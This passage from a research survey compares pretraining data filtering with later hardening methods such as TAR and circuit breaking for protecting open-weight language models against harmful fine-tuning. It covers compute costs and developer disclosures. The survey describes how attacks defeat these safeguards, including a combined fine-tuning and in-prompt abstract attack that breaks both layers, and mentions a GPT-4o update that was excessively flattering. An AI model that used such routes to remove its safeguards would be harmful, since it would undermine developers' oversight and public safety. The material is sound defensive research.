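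| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 imitating SafeLM on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2 imitating SafeLM on SafeLM's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 imitating a post-trained model on its own responses | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

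The four versions of SmolLM2 are useful to compare because they were all trained for safety after pretraining and have similar general ability. One is about three times as safe as the others, so the method matters even when the stage is the same. That version closed about two-thirds of the safety gap between ordinary post-training and SafeLM.

SafeLM is harder to compare. It is far less accurate and barely beats guessing on general knowledge, which could account for some of its apparent safety. Its 0.8% rate is also well below the 8.4% to 20.0% that Maini and colleagues measured after similar training, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the test. The late method still needs a teacher that learned its safety in pretraining, since the student that imitated a post-trained teacher gained nothing.

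The advantage also disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, leaving the student no safer than a model with ordinary post-training. SafeLM remained much safer than both, giving harmful answers to 23.2% of requests after fine-tuning with 20% harmful data and 40.8% with 40%. This is some evidence that pretraining has an advantage that late imitation doesn't capture, although SafeLM failed badly in Li, Tang and colleagues' test, which used harmful requests and answers.

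The same approach worked for knowledge. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B to imitate one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on hazardous biology, and compared it with a version trained with RMU. After fine-tuning on mathematics, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% to 36.3% with RMU, but only from 31.3% to 32.0% with imitation. Imitation reduced general ability more than RMU did, and the researchers didn't try to reteach the biology directly.

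Ordinary post-training can also have more lasting effects than people often assume. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness. The helpfulness training made the agents less safe, but the loss was much smaller than the gain from the safety training. Both stages had the same penalty for moving away from their starting point, so the penalty doesn't explain the difference.

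### What an early start is good for

The case for starting early is strongest for filtering. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became much less effective when they delayed its start, and they describe filtering only towards the end of training as "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout. This is to be expected, because filtering can't remove what a model has already learned.

Suppression, by contrast, acts on what the model has already learned, and it seems to need a fairly distinct representation of the subject. This would explain why starting later gave more resistance in *DETER*, and it doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford.

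Some exposure during pretraining probably helps safe behaviour survive harmless training later, but there is little reason to insist on starting at the first token. Under ordinary decoding, most of Sam and colleagues' best schedules began after a period of general training, and Feng and colleagues favour dividing the data between stages. Neither team varied only the timing and then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers, so it is still unknown whether an early start helps refusals survive a deliberate attack.

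## What does each approach cost, and do they work better together?

Filtering the pretraining data adds little to the cost of a pretraining run, but changing the filter afterwards means paying for the run again. Repeating a hardening stage costs a small fraction of that. Combining the two protects against more attacks than either does alone, but it fails when an attacker fine-tunes the model and also supplies the filtered-out information in the prompt.

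### The cost of one run

O'Brien and colleagues reported the compute used for their 6.9-billion-parameter models in unusual detail, so those models are convenient for comparing the two approaches. Pretraining one of them on 550 billion tokens took about 3.14 × 10^22 operations, or 15,632 hours of H100 time. Building and running their more elaborate filter took 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the compute used for pretraining. About 70% of the filter's compute was used to build it, mostly to have larger language models write and label examples for its classifier. A developer only has to build the filter once and can reuse it on later models.

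The 0.83% figure somewhat understates the GPU time that filtering needed. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time for pretraining. That works out to less than 1% of the GPUs' peak speed, so better engineering could probably make filtering much faster.

TAR's cost takes some estimating. Suppose a developer applies it to the same model with the settings that Tamirisa and colleagues used for hazardous knowledge. Each of the 750 loops simulates 64 attack steps and measures the safety loss at every fourth step, which makes 80 batches. One more batch preserves ordinary abilities. With 64 examples per batch and 256 tokens per example, the total is

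750 × 81 × 64 × 256 ≈ 1 billion tokens

If TAR uses as much compute per token as pretraining did, it needs 1/550 of the pretraining compute, or about 28 GPU-hours. It probably runs less efficiently because it keeps moving data between GPU and ordinary memory, so the table's upper estimate is ten times as high. The estimate excludes TAR's first stage, failed attempts, and human data labelling.

| Step, for a 6.9-billion-parameter model | H100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
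|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 550 billion tokens | 15,632 | $31,000 |
| Building and running the filter | 130 to 3,000 | $260 to $6,000 |
| TAR, one run | 28 to 280 | $56 to $560 |
| Circuit breaking, one run | Less than 1 | Less than $2 |

Other late methods take about as much compute as those in the last two rows. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a defence against attacks that delete a model's internal refusal signal, takes about two minutes on one A100. *Q-realign* (2026) repairs a model's safety while quantizing it, and needs 1.4 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other, which takes 48 GPU-hours for a model of about that size.

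O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because of the compute it needs. TAR does need a lot for a hardening method, though the exclusion seems odd when a pretraining run takes 55 to 550 times as much. One TAR run is also rarely enough. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each hazardous subject, and had to retrain when they found a new weakness.

TAR also needs more compute as the attacks it simulates get longer. If it simulated 10,000 steps instead of 64, to match O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, it would use about 154 billion tokens by the same arithmetic, or 28% of the pretraining run. So TAR needs little compute largely because it simulates short attacks.

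Testing a defence can easily take longer than applying it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* takes two minutes to apply, but one of the attacks used to evaluate it takes 30 to 60 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. At that rate, trying 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for most of their attacks, would take about 1,360 GPU-hours. Both approaches need such tests, but a developer who learns from them that a filter is weak has already spent the compute on pretraining.

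### Changing course

A developer could run TAR every week for about ten years, or about one year on the pessimistic estimate, before spending as much as one new pretraining run costs. This is an advantage when policies or threats change.

Revising a filter is much harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a filter's failures may show up only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start from scratch. Even choosing a filter by experiment is expensive. The contract that paid for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* was worth $476,000.

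Repeating only the last phase of pretraining with a new filter would take less compute than repeating all of it. In *Deep Ignorance* that phase used about 9% of the tokens. But the model would already have learned from the other 91%. O'Brien and colleagues combined stronger and weaker filters across the two phases but didn't test an unfiltered first phase. Rathi and Radford's results on late filtering suggest that filtering only the last phase would work badly.

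Developers also have to choose a filter before they know every threat. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has 6,178 terms, all from papers that experts had already identified as relevant, so it could miss a technique that scientists describe later in new vocabulary. And if developers learn that a subject is dangerous only after pretraining, the knowledge is already in the weights. Short of retraining, they can then only harden the model, use unlearning, or rely on controls outside the model.

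A developer's options after release depend on who holds the weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version, but anyone with the old one could keep using it, and an attacker would have good reason to do so.

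Much of hardening's cost advantage therefore disappears when the weights go public. The developer can then no longer change either the hardening or the filtering in the released model, and filtering is the longer-lasting protection where knowledge is concerned. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how a limited group uses a model and revise the safeguards while they still can.

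### Who loses useful knowledge

Either approach can take knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out more than necessary. Their strong filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, and a random sample of 100 of those terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly".

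The strong filter did little damage to general knowledge. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 55.5% with it and 56.1% without filtering. But these benchmarks contain little specialist virology, so they barely measure what a vaccine researcher would lose.

A more selective filter may do nearly as well. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both phases to keep harmless documents from being removed, the general average was 57.4%. The average on the unwanted subject was 30.5%, compared with 29.9% for the strong filter and 39.7% for no filter. They trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance, but the results give little reason to prefer the strong filter.

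TAR does more damage to unrelated subjects, though the model can still learn them to some extent through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics text raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users could end up with a poor model if their data includes text on the suppressed subject. A hospital fine-tuning a model on notes about infectious disease might have this problem.

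A company that runs its own model can restore some of the knowledge removed by filtering for selected users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model on filtered data, then letting it consult a restricted database when it works for a trusted user. This relies on the ability of filtered models to use information in the prompt. With open weights, the developer can't control who supplies that information.

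### Filtering and circuit breaking together

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), and repeated their attacks. One attack, few-shot prompting, put 16 sample questions with correct answers in the prompt. Another altered the model's internal activations, using changes optimized on 32 questions to work on new ones. The table also covers their test with a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt.

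| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompts | Some protection | More protection | Strong protection |
| Altered activations | Weak on multiple choice, good on the other test | Better than filtering on multiple choice, worse on the other test | More protection than filtering alone |
| Fine-tuning on the subject | Substantial protection | Little protection | Similar to filtering, perhaps slightly better |
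| Abstract in the prompt | No protection | Good protection | Good protection |
| Fine-tuning and an abstract | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two methods complement each other because a harmful answer requires both information and the ability to process it. Filtering limits what the weights contain but doesn't stop the model from using information from elsewhere. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, but a little fine-tuning restores that processing.

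This also explains why the joint attack succeeds. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model any biology, since the abstract provides it. The fine-tuning only has to undo circuit breaking, and even training on harmless text can do that. The joint attack might therefore need far less training than an attack on filtering alone, although O'Brien and colleagues don't establish how little is enough.

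Combining the two approaches is valuable against people who try a single kind of attack, and for models behind a service, where users can't fine-tune freely. Against someone with the weights and the right documents, the combination is probably only as durable as circuit breaking. Layered defences are often justified by multiplying their failure rates. If two layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 1% would get through. The failures are no longer independent when an attacker knows about both layers and can defeat them one at a time.

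A more tamper-resistant hardening stage might close this gap. O'Brien and colleagues tried only circuit breaking and LAT, and Casper and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved. They also note that nobody had directly tested whether large models without knowledge of a subject are worse at searching for information about it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. If the same is true of models, filtering could still hinder an attacker whose model can search the web.

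### What developers disclose

Several large developers say they filter harmful material out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from Google (about Gemma 3), Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In these statements, no developer explains precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result.

OpenAI has disclosed the most about an open-weight release. It trained the gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens and reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, in particular to keep out hazardous biology. OpenAI therefore didn't have to build new ones, but it relied on filters from a model released more than a year earlier. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, adds that the company roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets.

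According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's study found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. This seems at odds with the results in *Deep Ignorance*, and too little detail is public to explain why. The filters may have been too weak, or the model may have learned the subject from the remaining data during a much larger training run. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data developers filtered and how much computing power they used to filter it.

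Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that, even with OpenAI's own training tools, this copy did not reach the "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The test measures how much harm the model could do without its safeguards, not how long the safeguards last. If that level of harm is acceptable, the release doesn't depend on tamper resistance. But the result can become outdated as attackers get better data and methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if that happens.

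METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method for these tests. The review covered only the two categories above, not the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. For a later family of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* relies on the original results instead of new tests, because the new training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable if the new models are no more capable than the originals.

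Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model apart from gpt-oss whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release, whereas six of the ten leading 2025 models they reviewed had documented data curation. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

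The missing tests matter because people do modify these models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that users had made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, and thousands of similar versions of other advanced models. It also notes that developers have no shared standards for deciding when to release weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models, since testing only inputs and outputs can't show what someone could do by modifying the model.

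A developer that offers a model through a service can monitor its use, check who the customers are, and retrain or withdraw the model. Filtering is less essential there, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that it is still useful because classifiers on prompts and answers are unlikely to stop every attack. They also suggest using resistance to fine-tuning as evidence that a model really lacks a dangerous ability. A developer could include this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

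### Capability control as a separate goal

In a position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat limits on dangerous abilities as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, because a request can be reasonable from a student and alarming from someone else. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. The paper defines capability control as hard limits that apply in every context. For example, a model should never give detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user gives.

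In their view, treating these limits as a by-product of alignment encourages developers to rely on training alone. They propose controls at three levels: the training data, the model's weights and activations, and the system around the model, such as output filters and restrictions on tools. Hardening and unlearning belong to the second level. Each level has different weaknesses, so they recommend using all three.

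They answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would refuse dangerous requests anyway, so it wouldn't need separate limits. They reply that developers need a backstop because alignment depends on context, which attackers manipulate. The second is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without harming the rest. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making dangerous knowledge harder to extract still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

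Distinguishing capability control from alignment is useful because developers often confuse a model that can't do something with one that won't. But a limit that applies in every context also restricts legitimate researchers, and Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict has no clean solution. They also conjecture that most of the performance loss from safety training comes from capability control rather than alignment. Their main evidence is over-refusal, which could equally result from badly judged alignment.

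For open-weight models, they consider control of the training data the most robust defence, citing *Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining*. *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that this defence holds for knowledge, but *Safety Pretraining* is much weaker evidence that it holds for behaviour, because Li, Tang and colleagues easily broke its model, SafeLM, with harmful fine-tuning.

How well a defense deters attackers also depends on how much it raises their costs. If suitable data is easy to find, fine-tuning is so cheap that a tenfold increase in computing cost would deter very few attackers.
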